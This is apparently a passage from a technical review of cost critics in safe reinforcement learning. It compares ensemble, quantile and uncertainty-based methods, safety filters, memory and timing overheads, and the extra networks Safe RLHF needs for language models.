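Here μ is the critics' average, σ is their spread, and ρ is the correlation between their safety and reward estimates. The weights u_s and u_r, whose squares add up to 1, set the relative importance of safety and reward, and β sets the overall caution. For a single value and two critics, β = 1 gives exactly the lower of the two estimates.

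With equal weights, β = 1, σ_s = 4, σ_r = 3 and ρ = −0.5, COP-Q lowers the safety estimate by 2.8 and the reward estimate by 0.8. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would lower the reward estimate by 2.1. With the negative correlation, a critic that underestimates safety tends to overestimate reward, so the errors partly cancel in the total and less caution is needed. If the safety value is a cost, u_s is negative and the formula raises the cost estimate. A negative correlation then increases the caution about reward, so copying the formula without checking the sign of u_s could produce the wrong adjustment.

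In tests with a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode, COP-Q's costs ended near or below the limit. On the navigation tasks, learners that applied caution to cost separately from reward had costs close to zero but much lower reward. In a separate speed-limit test, SAC-Lagrangian, which has a single cost critic, exceeded the cost limit on three of four robots.

COP-Q became unstable on Hopper and Humanoid when the safety signal showed only whether the robot was upright. The critics then gave nearly identical safety estimates, which made the correlation hard to calculate. Li and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal but give no training times.

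### Ensembles and cautious exploration

CAL, a method by Wu and colleagues, trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their spread to their average estimate, which gives a cautious estimate, Q_c. It also adds a quadratic penalty, like the one that stabilised the multiplier network, so the weight on cost in the policy update is λ + 10(Q_c − d), or zero if that sum is negative. With λ = 0.5 and d = 2.5, a cautious estimate of 2.6 gives a weight of 1.5, and an estimate of 2.4 gives zero.

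CAL's running time depends heavily on how often it trains. The original experiments used 20 updates per environment step, with the robot's actual speed as a dense cost signal. Li and colleagues used one update per step in their comparison because frequent updates with costs of only 0 or 1 quickly made the policy too cautious.

ORAC, from McCarthy and colleagues (2025), predicts a distribution of possible costs and uses the upper part of that distribution. It also explores actions that might have high reward and low cost. This exploration can exceed the cost budget even if the final policy is safe, because an off-policy learner may collect data with a different policy from the one it is training.

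COX-Q, the method of Li, Kooij and Spaan, tries to control both costs. It trains five reward critics and five cost critics, each predicting 25 or 32 quantiles, or evenly spaced points of the distribution. On the speed-limit and driving tasks, it pools the reward quantiles and the cost quantiles separately, and can drop the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles. If the pooled cost quantiles were 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, dropping the lowest two would raise their mean from 2 to about 3.3.

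To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's average action. In states within the cost limit, it shifts the action toward higher reward. In other states, it adjusts the direction so that predicted reward doesn't fall and predicted cost doesn't rise. It also shortens the shift to keep the predicted cost within the limit. For example, if the predicted cost is 1.8, the limit is 2.5, and each unit of shift adds 0.2, the shift can be at most 3.5 units. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it, COX-Q doesn't shift the action.

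Li and colleagues tested the methods in a driving simulator with a cost limit close to zero. The table gives collisions in 2,000 test drives, with collisions and off-road events during 512,000 training steps in brackets.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 331 (3,697) | 183 (4,969) | 195 (5,513) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 (1,570) | 33 (1,755) | 55 (1,965) |
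| CAL | 186 (1,544) | 23 (739) | 36 (1,675) |
| ORAC | 97 (3,215) | 18 (3,589) | 28 (3,837) |
| COX-Q | 99 (1,665) | 12 (1,123) | 21 (1,794) |

COX-Q had a similar number of test collisions to ORAC or fewer, and at most about half as many unsafe events during training. ORAC's low figure for overtaking is misleading because its car failed to reach the goal in time in 887 of the 2,000 drives. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the ORAC version in this test used COX-Q's critics, so small differences mean little.

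On navigation tasks, COX-Q's quantile critics did about as well without the new exploration method. The cost critics underestimated costs early in training, and Li and colleagues conclude that this bias limited performance more than exploration did. They don't report training times. COX-Q trains ten critics instead of SAC-Lagrangian's three, and it also computes gradients through them whenever it chooses an exploratory action. In the driving test, the reward and cost critics shared a network body, which reduced this extra computation.

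### Planning for the worst half

Keswani and colleagues designed SL-SAC to protect against rare episodes with very high costs. It has six reward critics and one cost critic, which predicts a distribution of costs. The policy update uses the average of the worst half of the predicted costs, and the update to the multiplier λ uses the same average over recent episodes. If four episodes have costs of 0, 10, 20 and 60, their mean of 22.5 is within a budget of 25, but the worst half averages 40, so λ rises.

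Averaging over a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes makes the estimate less reliable. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. For δ = 1, the bound is 1.4 for the worst half of outcomes and 3.2 for the worst tenth.

On ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, SL-SAC had or tied for the lowest average cost on seven. Among methods that stayed within the limit, it had the highest reward on only four tasks, all speed-limit tasks. On Point Goal, SL-SAC had a reward of 11.0 and a cost of 16.9, while SAC-Lagrangian had a reward of 15.0 and a cost of 20.0. SL-SAC suits a designer who wants to limit bad episodes, but it can get less reward when only the average cost matters.

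SL-SAC trains its six reward critics with added noise, which keeps them from becoming too similar. Adding the same noise to the cost critic made training less stable. SL-SAC remained effective with only two reward critics, so the larger ensemble doesn't explain all of its performance. When it used the lowest of all six reward estimates, it failed to learn to walk on Walker2d.

SL-SAC took 6.57 hours to run a million steps on Ant and 6.22 hours on Walker2d, which was 18% and 3% longer than SAC-Lagrangian. But SAC-Lagrangian took 16% longer on Ant than SAC with a PID multiplier, which should need almost the same computation. The 18% gap on Ant may therefore be partly due to differences between programs or machines.

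### Caution that hides the safe direction

An overly cautious cost critic can also make learning harder. If it estimates a cost of 8 for crossing a hazard and 2 for going round it, the policy can use the difference to learn to go round. If added caution raises the estimates to 9 and 8, the difference shrinks from 6 to 1 and the policy loses most of that signal.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses an Uncertain Safety Critic, which penalises estimates more when they are uncertain. It treats an estimate as uncertain if the stored step would strongly affect the critic's parameters. The penalty weight doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The critic then adjusts the most uncertain estimates towards those of similar steps with less uncertainty.

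The design has one cost critic and no ensemble. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets, on three tasks for a simulated car.

| Cost critic | Car Goal 2 | Car Button 1 | Car Button 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.74 (5.36) | 6.20 (9.50) | 7.51 (10.30) |
| Ordinary | 7.54 (5.65) | 5.12 (5.96) | 2.48 (4.04) |
| Conservative everywhere | 8.65 (5.28) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.45 (6.49) |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 8.84 (5.05) | 6.38 (6.01) | 7.69 (6.32) |

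The Uncertain Safety Critic had the highest reward on all three tasks. The paper's main result, a reduction in violations of about 40%, is relative to a learner with no cost critic. The ordinary cost critic had a lower cost than the Uncertain Safety Critic on both button tasks, although it lost most of its reward on Car Button 2. If the value of 5 given for these tasks is the cost limit, only the ordinary critic met it, and only on Car Button 2.

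In a separate test on Car Goal 2, the new method cut the error in the slope of the cost estimates by 83% compared with the ordinary critic. This supports the explanation that more accurate slopes helped the policy.

Bethell and colleagues report no training times. Their uncertainty formula, as written, requires inverting a huge matrix with one row for every parameter of the critic. An equivalent calculation needs only a 256 × 256 matrix for a batch of 256 steps, but it still requires a separate gradient for each step, which ordinary training doesn't.

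### The safety paradox

As the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations for the cost critic to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox. They study agents that must avoid violations entirely, and estimate the danger of a state by

F(s) = E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.97, a violation 10 steps ahead gives 0.74, and one 100 steps ahead gives 0.05.

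They prove that the expected relative error of an estimate from K sampled episodes is at most

|ln γ|σ/√K + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. Suppose an agent starts 10 steps from a hazard and at each step moves either one step closer or one step away. If it moves closer 90% of the time, it reaches the hazard after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If it moves closer only 60% of the time, the figures are 50 and 35. With 100 sampled episodes, the bound rises from about 2% to about 520%.

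The second figure is too loose to predict the actual error, but it shows how much the guarantee weakens. Yang and colleagues use a similar random walk, but their formula for its variance mistakenly multiplies by the square of the starting distance instead of the distance itself. This exaggerates the growth but doesn't reverse it.

In their experiments, violations made up less than 1% of the replay memory on nearly all of 14 tasks by the end of training. The memory had room for all 2 million steps of a run, so it still held the learner's early violations. At 1%, a batch of 256 steps contains two or three violations on average. At 0.1%, more than three-quarters of batches contain none. A robot that uses its full budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 violates the constraint on 2.5% of steps, so violations are scarcest when the budget is close to zero.

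Yang and colleagues train a second policy that seeks violations while staying close to the main one. The second policy starts collecting half of the data once more than 95% of recent states appear safe. The learner reweights this data to account for its coming from a different policy. In most tasks, the method raised the share of violations in the memory about tenfold and made the danger estimates more accurate.

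On Point Goal, the second policy cut the average number of unsafe steps per episode from 0.61 to 0.09, while reward fell from 26.5 to 25.8. SAC-Lagrangian averaged as few unsafe steps, but its reward was only 14.7. The method adds a policy and a second network for estimating danger. Yang and colleagues report about two hours per run but not how much of that time these additions take. They intend the method for simulators, where deliberate violations do no real damage.

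Replaying rare violations more often takes less computation, and Li and colleagues suggest it for tasks with sparse costs. Yang and colleagues argue that it is of limited use if the replay memory contains very few violations.

### Using the cost critic after training

A trained SAC policy normally runs without its critics, so the extra networks described so far add no computation on the robot after training. *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, a manual page for the skrl software library, marks the critics as needed only during training. A designer can still keep the cost critic to check each action before the robot takes it.

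*Learning to Be Safe* (2020), by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, presents a method called SQRL. The policy proposes several actions, and a safety critic rules out those whose estimated chance of failure is too high. *Recovery RL* (2021), by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, trains a second policy to reduce danger. If the safety critic rejects the main policy's action, the second policy takes over.

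A regulator can instead scale the action down until the critic's estimate is acceptable. This works only if a smaller action is safer, which isn't true when a car needs to brake hard. A more thorough filter, called a receding-horizon shield, uses a model of the environment to predict the next several steps, takes one action and then plans again.

A filter needs a separate cost estimate, which can come from one head of a shared-trunk critic. A combined critic can't provide this estimate, because a total of 4 at λ = 1 could mean a reward of 12 and a cost of 8, or a reward of 4 and no cost.

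The extra computation depends mainly on how many actions the filter checks. Suppose the robot has 60 sensor readings and two controls, and each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Evaluating a network once then takes about 82,000 multiplications. The table's figures are based on a processor that performs 10 billion multiplications per second and a learned model of the environment the same size as the other networks.

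| What runs at each step | Network evaluations | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 0.01 |
| One check, with a recovery policy if needed | 2 or 3 | 0.02 |
| Ten scaled versions of one action | 11 | 0.09 |
| 100 proposed actions | 101 | 0.8 |
| 100 proposed actions, each simulated 10 steps ahead | 2,901 | 24 |

A robot that must act every 20 milliseconds could easily check 100 actions, but it would not have time to run the full simulation. An ensemble of five cost critics would require five times as many checks.

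The filter also depends on the critic's accuracy. A cost critic trained on the unfiltered policy assumes that nothing will block later actions, so the filter may reject an action that it could have made safe by intervening later. If the filter operates during training, the robot never tries the blocked actions, so the learner gets no evidence that a rejection was mistaken. In a simulator, the designer can correct this by letting some blocked actions through and recording their actual cost.

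## Counting and timing the extra computation

A designer can reliably estimate the extra memory a cost critic needs from the sizes of the networks before running anything. Running time is harder to predict because it also depends on the simulator, the number of gradient steps and the code.

### A small PPO learner

Suppose the robot has 60 observations and two controls, and each network has two hidden layers of 64 units. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has nm weights and m biases, so a critic with one output has

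(60 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 8,129 parameters.

The policy has two outputs for the average action and two more numbers for its spread, which gives it 8,196 parameters. Plain PPO therefore trains 16,325 parameters, and a cost critic increases that total by 50%.

For each of the cost critic's parameters, the learner stores the parameter itself, its gradient and the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser. These four numbers take 16 bytes, so the cost critic takes about 130 kilobytes. The learner also stores each step's cost, predicted cost, cost advantage and training target, which take another 480 kilobytes for a batch of 30,000 steps. The observations in the same batch take 7.2 megabytes, so the cost critic raises the learner's total memory by only about 7%.

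The 50% figure assumes that the policy and the critics have similar sizes. In the main experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, the policy has four layers of 32 units and each critic has five layers of 256. For their point robot, the policy has about 5,300 parameters and each critic about 280,000, so adding a cost critic almost doubles the total. Long observations also make critics larger. In *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning problems by Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), the largest observation has 4,280 numbers. A critic with two layers of 64 units would need about 278,000 parameters for that observation, 34 times as many as a critic with the same layers would need for the point robot.

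### Trained and stored networks in SAC

SAC has more networks because every critic has a target copy. The copies need no gradients or optimiser averages, but they take up memory and the learner evaluates them at each update.

| Learner | Trained networks | Target copies | Stored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| SAC with one cost critic | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| SAC with a pair of cost critics | 5 | 4 | 9 |

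OmniSafe's version also keeps a copy of the policy, which adds one stored network to each row. Tomilin and colleagues use two cost critics.

With two layers of 256 units, each critic has about 82,000 parameters. Adding one cost critic and its target copy increases the trained parameters by a third, the stored parameters by 40% and memory use by 1.6 megabytes. A replay buffer of a million steps takes about 500 megabytes, mostly for observations, and recording the cost of each step adds 4 megabytes. Together, these additions raise total memory use by about 1%. This rarely matters on a modern computer, but an extra critic does matter when the networks are language models with billions of parameters.

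A combined critic leaves the learner with SAC's five stored networks. It still needs the recorded costs for relabelling.

### What each further constraint adds

The designs differ much more when there are several constraints. The table gives the number of parameters each design adds to the small PPO learner for K constraints.

| Design | Formula | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate critic for each cost | 8,129K | 8,129 | 24,387 | 81,290 |
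| One cost critic with a head for each cost | 8,064 + 65K | 8,129 | 8,259 | 8,714 |
| One trunk for reward and all costs | 65K | 65 | 195 | 650 |
| Combined critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten separate cost critics make the learner six times as large, while ten extra heads on the reward critic make it 4% larger. In SAC, each separate cost critic adds one trained network and one target copy, so a learner with K cost critics trains 3 + K networks and stores 5 + 2K.

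The policy update can also take more computation as the number of constraints, K, grows. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) analyse a trust-region step that handles all the constraints at once. It needs K cost gradients and about K² inner products between vectors with one entry per policy parameter. They summarise the computation as growing with K², but when K is small the gradients take up most of it. With ten constraints and the small policy, the 100 inner products take less than a million multiplications in total. A single gradient over 30,000 steps takes about 700 million, so in practice the computation grows roughly in proportion to K.

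### Why parameters predict time badly

A network can use a parameter once or hundreds of times per observation. When Tomilin and colleagues trained robots from camera images, the policy and the critics shared an image encoder, which slides small filters across the picture. Based on their settings, this encoder has about 76,000 parameters and performs 3.1 million multiplications per image. The cost critic's own layers have 526,000 parameters but perform only 0.5 million multiplications. Giving the cost critic a separate encoder would add few parameters but a lot of arithmetic.

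Hardware also affects how computing time grows with network size. A graphics processor does many multiplications at once, and starting each operation takes a roughly fixed time, however small the network. In the walking-robot experiments of Kim and colleagues, the ten full-size cost critics had about ten times as many parameters as the single ten-headed critic but took only 2.4 times as long.

Parameter counts also leave out the number of gradient steps, which accounted for most of the spread in the update times Kanwar and colleagues measured.

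### The share of the run

The time that a cost critic adds to a run depends on how much of the run goes on training critics. If critic updates take a share f of the total time and become g times as long, the total time is multiplied by

1 + f(g − 1)

A cost critic the same size as the reward critic doubles the critic updates, so g = 2 and the run becomes longer by the fraction f. With K separate cost critics, g = 1 + K.

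The share f is large in Tomilin and colleagues' fast simulator. On a single H100 graphics processor, plain PPO completed 500 million steps of a reaching task in 13 minutes, training on each step six times. Evaluating its critic once takes about 265,000 multiplications, and a training pass takes roughly three times as many, so the critic needed about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications in all. At an assumed 10 trillion multiplications per second, that takes 4 minutes, which makes f about 0.3. One cost critic would therefore extend the run from 13 minutes to about 17, and three would extend it to about 25.

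Suppose the same learner instead uses Safety-Gymnasium, which runs on ordinary processors. In the same study, this simulator's speed peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task. At 10,000 steps per second, simulating 500 million steps takes about 14 hours. The cost critic still adds 4 minutes, which is about 0.5% of the run. Massively parallel training therefore makes the whole run much shorter but increases the cost critic's relative overhead.

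*SB-TRPO* (2025) concludes that training critics is expensive, but its timings cover only the updates and not the whole run.

Even with a slow simulator, f can be large, especially in off-policy training. Milosevic and colleagues report about 90 steps per second on an A100 graphics processor for their survival-based learners, or three hours for a million steps. A simulator running at 1,000 steps per second would account for only 17 minutes of that. If updates took the other 90% of the time, with equal time for each trained network, going from SAC's three trained networks to four would lengthen the run by about 30%. The survival-based learners avoid this increase because they change only the critic's target. Milosevic and colleagues report no added running time, but they don't claim a general speed advantage.

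### Hours on industrial planning tasks

Ramanujam and colleagues timed eight constrained learners from OmniSafe on tasks such as scheduling power plants and managing stock. Every run used the same type of rented machine, with four CPU cores and one T4 GPU. The table gives training times in hours for six of the learners on seven of the eleven tasks. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy method whose policy has no built-in randomness.

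| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Power plants, single site | 4.46 | 4.43 | 4.66 | 3.71 | 9.18 | 7.71 |
| Power plants, with a network | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 3.24 | 3.71 | 5.72 |
| Inventory | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 2.60 | 3.07 |
| Maintenance | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 4.02 |
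| Maintenance, random failures | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.19 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Air separation | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.38 | 13.57 | 8.80 | 5.72 |

All eight learners have a cost critic, so these differences don't measure how much time a cost critic adds. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian took almost the same time on every task, which suggests that solving for a constrained step takes little longer than applying a multiplier.

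Across all eleven tasks, SAC-Lagrangian took between 1.3 and 6.9 times as long as CPO. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the slower off-policy runs to sampling from the replay memory and evaluating paired critics. The timings of Tomilin and colleagues support part of this explanation. Without a cost critic in either, their plain SAC took 41 minutes and their plain PPO took 13. SAC trained on each step 16 times on average, compared with six times for PPO.

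Some entries have no obvious explanation. With random failures added to the maintenance task, CPO took 2.4 times as long and SAC-Lagrangian took 27% less time, although the networks were presumably the same. FOCOPS was faster than CPO on the power-plant tasks but 5.6 times slower on air separation. SAC-Lagrangian took longer than DDPG-Lagrangian on six of the eleven tasks, although Ramanujam and colleagues describe DDPG-Lagrangian as consistently the slowest. Differences in settings or machine load may affect the times as much as an extra network does.

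The slower learners weren't safer either. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit of 25 in five of the eight main tasks, SAC-Lagrangian in two and DDPG-Lagrangian in one.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) provides a closer comparison of cost critics. On Safety Gym, CAL, which trains several cost critics, took 7% longer than SAC with an ordinary multiplier. The paper's own method took 2.7 times as long as SAC because it estimates its policy's gradient from many random samples. The 7% is only a rough guide to the time that extra cost critics add, since CAL also changes the policy update. Keswani and colleagues attribute the extra running time of SL-SAC to its six reward critics and its noisy optimiser, and don't mention the cost critic.

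### A slower update in the same learner

Comparing two versions of one learner removes many of these differences. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) modifies the policy update to make exploration safer. The learner first finds a nearby policy that performs worse, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the real policy. This requires an additional trust-region step. *SHAPO* also changes critic training in a similar way.

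They timed the method on Point Goal using a trust-region learner with a PID multiplier. The runs used ten processor cores and five simulators in parallel, and each figure is an average of five runs of 10 million steps.

| Version | Time per update | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 seconds | 85 minutes |
| SHAPO | 5.5 seconds | 100 minutes |

The times reported by Mani and colleagues suggest a fairly even split between updates and data collection, although they say that collecting data takes up most of the running time. The updates became 1.375 times as long and the whole run 1.18 times as long, so the formula gives f = 0.18/0.375, or about 0.47, where f covers all updates, to the policy as well as the critics. The extra 15 minutes also correspond to 600 updates at 1.5 extra seconds each, and 600 ordinary updates at 4 seconds take 40 of the original 85 minutes. The published times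 are rounded, so the true share could be different.

Both versions have the same critics, so the modified update accounts for the extra 15 minutes. Based on these timings, if training the cost critic took one of the four seconds, removing it would save about 10 minutes, or 12% of the run.

### Two comparisons from 2023

Two older sets of timings show how much other factors can affect running time, though they are mainly of historical interest because the hardware and code have changed. Kim, Lee and Oh timed their safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) against four other constrained learners on a 2014-era Xeon processor and a GTX Titan X graphics card. The Point Goal runs lasted 5 million steps, and those with the four-legged Mini-Cheetah robot lasted 3 million.

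| Learner | Point Goal (hours) | Mini-Cheetah (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.61 | 1.99 |
| OffTRC | 4.86 | 6.54 |
| SDAC | 7.96 | 8.36 |
| WCSAC | 19.07 | 16.41 |
| CVPO | 47.43 | – |

All five methods estimate costs with critics, yet the slowest took 18 times as long as the fastest. Kim, Lee and Oh attribute CPO's speed to its lack of a replay memory, and WCSAC's slowness to more frequent network updates. CVPO solves a separate optimisation problem for every batch of states before it updates the policy network. SDAC and OffTRC are closely related trust-region methods, but SDAC's critics predict whole distributions of reward and cost. SDAC took 64% longer than OffTRC on Point Goal and 28% longer with Mini-Cheetah. The more elaborate cost critics may account for some of that increase, but the reward critics changed as well.

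The other comparison shows that a learner can be slow even without a cost critic. *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies constraints with known formulas, such as the balance of power in an electricity grid. In its method, RPO, the policy network chooses some of the controls, and a solver calculates the rest so that the equations hold. The learner then adjusts the action in up to ten small steps to satisfy the remaining limits. It can calculate violations directly from the formulas, so it trains no cost critic.

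The table gives training times in seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, averaged over five runs.

| Task | CPO | DDPG-Lagrangian | RPO with DDPG | SAC-Lagrangian | RPO with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 68.7 | 150.2 | 190.2 | 268.5 | 375.5 |
| Spring pendulum | 98.6 | 174.9 | 242.6 | 309.5 | 419.0 |
| Power grid with batteries | 288.8 | 498.9 | 4,462.1 | 892.7 | 4,828.4 |

On the first two tasks, RPO took 27% to 40% longer than the matching Lagrangian learner. The power grid task has 28 nonlinear equations and 58 limits, and its solver works by repeated approximation. On this task, RPO added 3,963 seconds to DDPG's running time and 3,936 to SAC's. These increases are nearly equal, so they almost certainly come from the solver and the adjustment steps, which both versions share. CPO, which uses a cost critic, finished the power grid task about 15 times faster than either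 version of RPO.

### Measuring the cost critic alone

No published study appears to have timed the same constrained learner with and without its cost critic while keeping everything else fixed. Kim and colleagues came closest for on-policy learning. They found that cost critics could become a bottleneck with many constraints, but they did not test a version without them. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) removes both the cost critic and the multiplier from a learner that controls teams in a combat game, but it compares casualties and reward, not running time. The full learner ended with two to three fewer casualties in one battle and about one fewer in another, without losing reward.

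A designer can make the missing measurement with three versions of one program.

| Version | Cost critic | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Not created | Fixed at 0 |
| Idle | Trained as usual | Fixed at 0 |
| Active | Trained as usual | Adaptive |

The idle version runs all the cost critic's computation, including its part in the policy update, and then multiplies the result by zero. The robot therefore learns the same behaviour as in the absent version, and the difference in running time between the two is the cost critic's overhead. Comparing only the absent and active versions would mix this overhead with the effects of a change in behaviour. For example, a robot trained with the active version may survive longer or touch fewer objects, which leaves the simulator fewer contacts to process.

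All three versions must take the same number of gradient steps. Many PPO programs stop their passes over a batch early if the policy has changed too much, so the designer should turn this off during the test. Creating another network also uses random numbers, which can change the starting weights of the other networks. Giving the cost critic its own random number generator prevents this.

The program needs separate timers for simulation, action selection, critic updates and policy updates. An on-policy learner may evaluate the cost critic while it collects data, and a single timer around data collection would count that evaluation as simulation. On a graphics processor, the program must wait for pending calculations to finish before it reads the clock, or it will record only the time taken to request them. The timings should exclude the first few updates, which often include compilation.

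Runs of the three versions should alternate on one otherwise idle machine, and a single pair of runs is not enough. An unexplained gap like the 16% one in Keswani and colleagues' timings would hide a 5% overhead.

The designer should record peak memory separately for the main processor and the graphics processor. Some programs reserve most of the graphics memory when they start, which hides any difference between versions. The designer has to disable this or measure the memory in use instead of the memory reserved.

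Finally, the designer should measure how long each design takes to reach a safe policy. One reasonable rule is to stop timing once the average cost has stayed within the budget for five evaluations in a row while the reward is above a chosen minimum. Without the minimum, a robot that stands still would count as a success. The test should compare the active version with the design that would replace it, such as a combined critic with the same multiplier rule. Suppose the combined critic takes 8.5 minutes per million steps and needs 9 million steps, while separate critics take 9.8 minutes per million and need 6 million. Separate critics then take 15% longer per step but reach a safe policy in 59 minutes instead of 77.

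## When the networks are language models

The cost critic of the small PPO robot took about 130 kilobytes of memory. If the policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters and the cost critic is the same size, the critic takes about 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte graphics card can hold. At this scale, the networks use most of the memory, not the stored observations.

The constrained problem applies directly to language models. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. Developers often train the policy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO trains the language model to write answers that score well. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists the four networks that this method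 needs at minimum: the policy, its critic, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting policy called the reference model. The learner penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model, which limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

### Scoring an answer and predicting the score

A safety constraint can add two more networks, a cost model and a cost critic. The cost model scores a finished answer for harm, doing the job that the simulator did for the robot. Developers train it on human labels before reinforcement learning starts and then freeze it. The cost critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer. It has to be updated throughout reinforcement learning because the prediction depends on how the current policy would finish the answer.

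Suppose the policy writes a 200-token answer and the cost model scores it +4, meaning harmful. The cost critic predicted −2 after 100 tokens and +3 after 120, because the answer turned from general advice to dangerous instructions in between. The one-step cost advantages of those 20 tokens add up to +5, so training discourages them in particular. Without a cost critic, training still uses the +4 score but penalizes all 200 tokens equally.

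### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained both extra networks after collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Two workers agreed on helpfulness 69% of the time and on safety 67% of the time, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

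The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings, and its loss also includes this term for every answer y:

−log σ(s × C(y))

Here C(y) is the cost score, s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This term makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. A score of +2 means an 88% probability of harm, and −2 means 12%. Without this term, rankings would determine only the differences between scores, so a limit on the average score would have no fixed meaning.

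The reinforcement learning itself follows PPO-Lagrangian, with one critic for reward, another for cost and the division by 1 + λ. The learner subtracts half of the penalty for drifting from the reference model from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. If k is the drift and β its weight, the combined signal is:

[(R − βk/2) − λ(C + βk/2)] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − βk/2

The drift penalty therefore keeps the same weight whatever the value of the multiplier λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), so the policy could drift further from the reference model as λ rose.

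The printed cost loss takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. PPO does this for reward, but it is a mistake for cost, which the policy should lower, because it leaves large changes unclipped. P3O takes the larger term for this reason. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping also solves the problem.

The multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's scores. Dai and colleagues set the limit on this average to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The limit applies to the average score, not the share of harmful answers, so with a limit of 0, one answer at −12 can offset four harmful answers at +3. Lowering the limit leaves a margin against this.

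Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds. By human judgement, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the final model's answers were also more helpful. Every round used new labels and newly trained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how much came from the cost critic.

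Dai and colleagues also combined the two scores into one reward, using seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. A single reward needs only one critic, so this comparison may have changed the number of critics as well as the multiplier. Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, 2025).

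### From 252 to 378 gigabytes

Language models are usually trained in mixed precision, which takes 16 bytes of memory per trained parameter: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the Adam optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB if trained and 14 GB if frozen. The table assumes every network is this size.

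| Learner | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 |
| Combined or shared-trunk critic | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model, cost model | 266 |
| Safe RLHF | Policy, reward critic, cost critic | Reference, reward model, cost model | 378 |

The cost critic accounts for 112 of the 126 GB that Safe RLHF adds. A designer who drops the critic but keeps the cost model therefore adds only 14 GB and still has a measured budget. With models ten times as large, the totals are 2,520 GB for ordinary RLHF and 3,780 GB for Safe RLHF, which require at least 32 and 48 graphics cards with 80 GB each. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it computes gradients.

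Published estimates vary with the counting rule. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per trained parameter and estimates 280 GB for ordinary RLHF. Safe RLHF would need 420 GB by the same rule.

Running time grows as well. *ReaL* (2024) divides one round of RLHF into six jobs: the policy generates answers; the reward model, critic and reference model each process them; and then the policy and critic train. Safe RLHF adds three jobs, because the cost model scores the answers and the cost critic evaluates them and trains.

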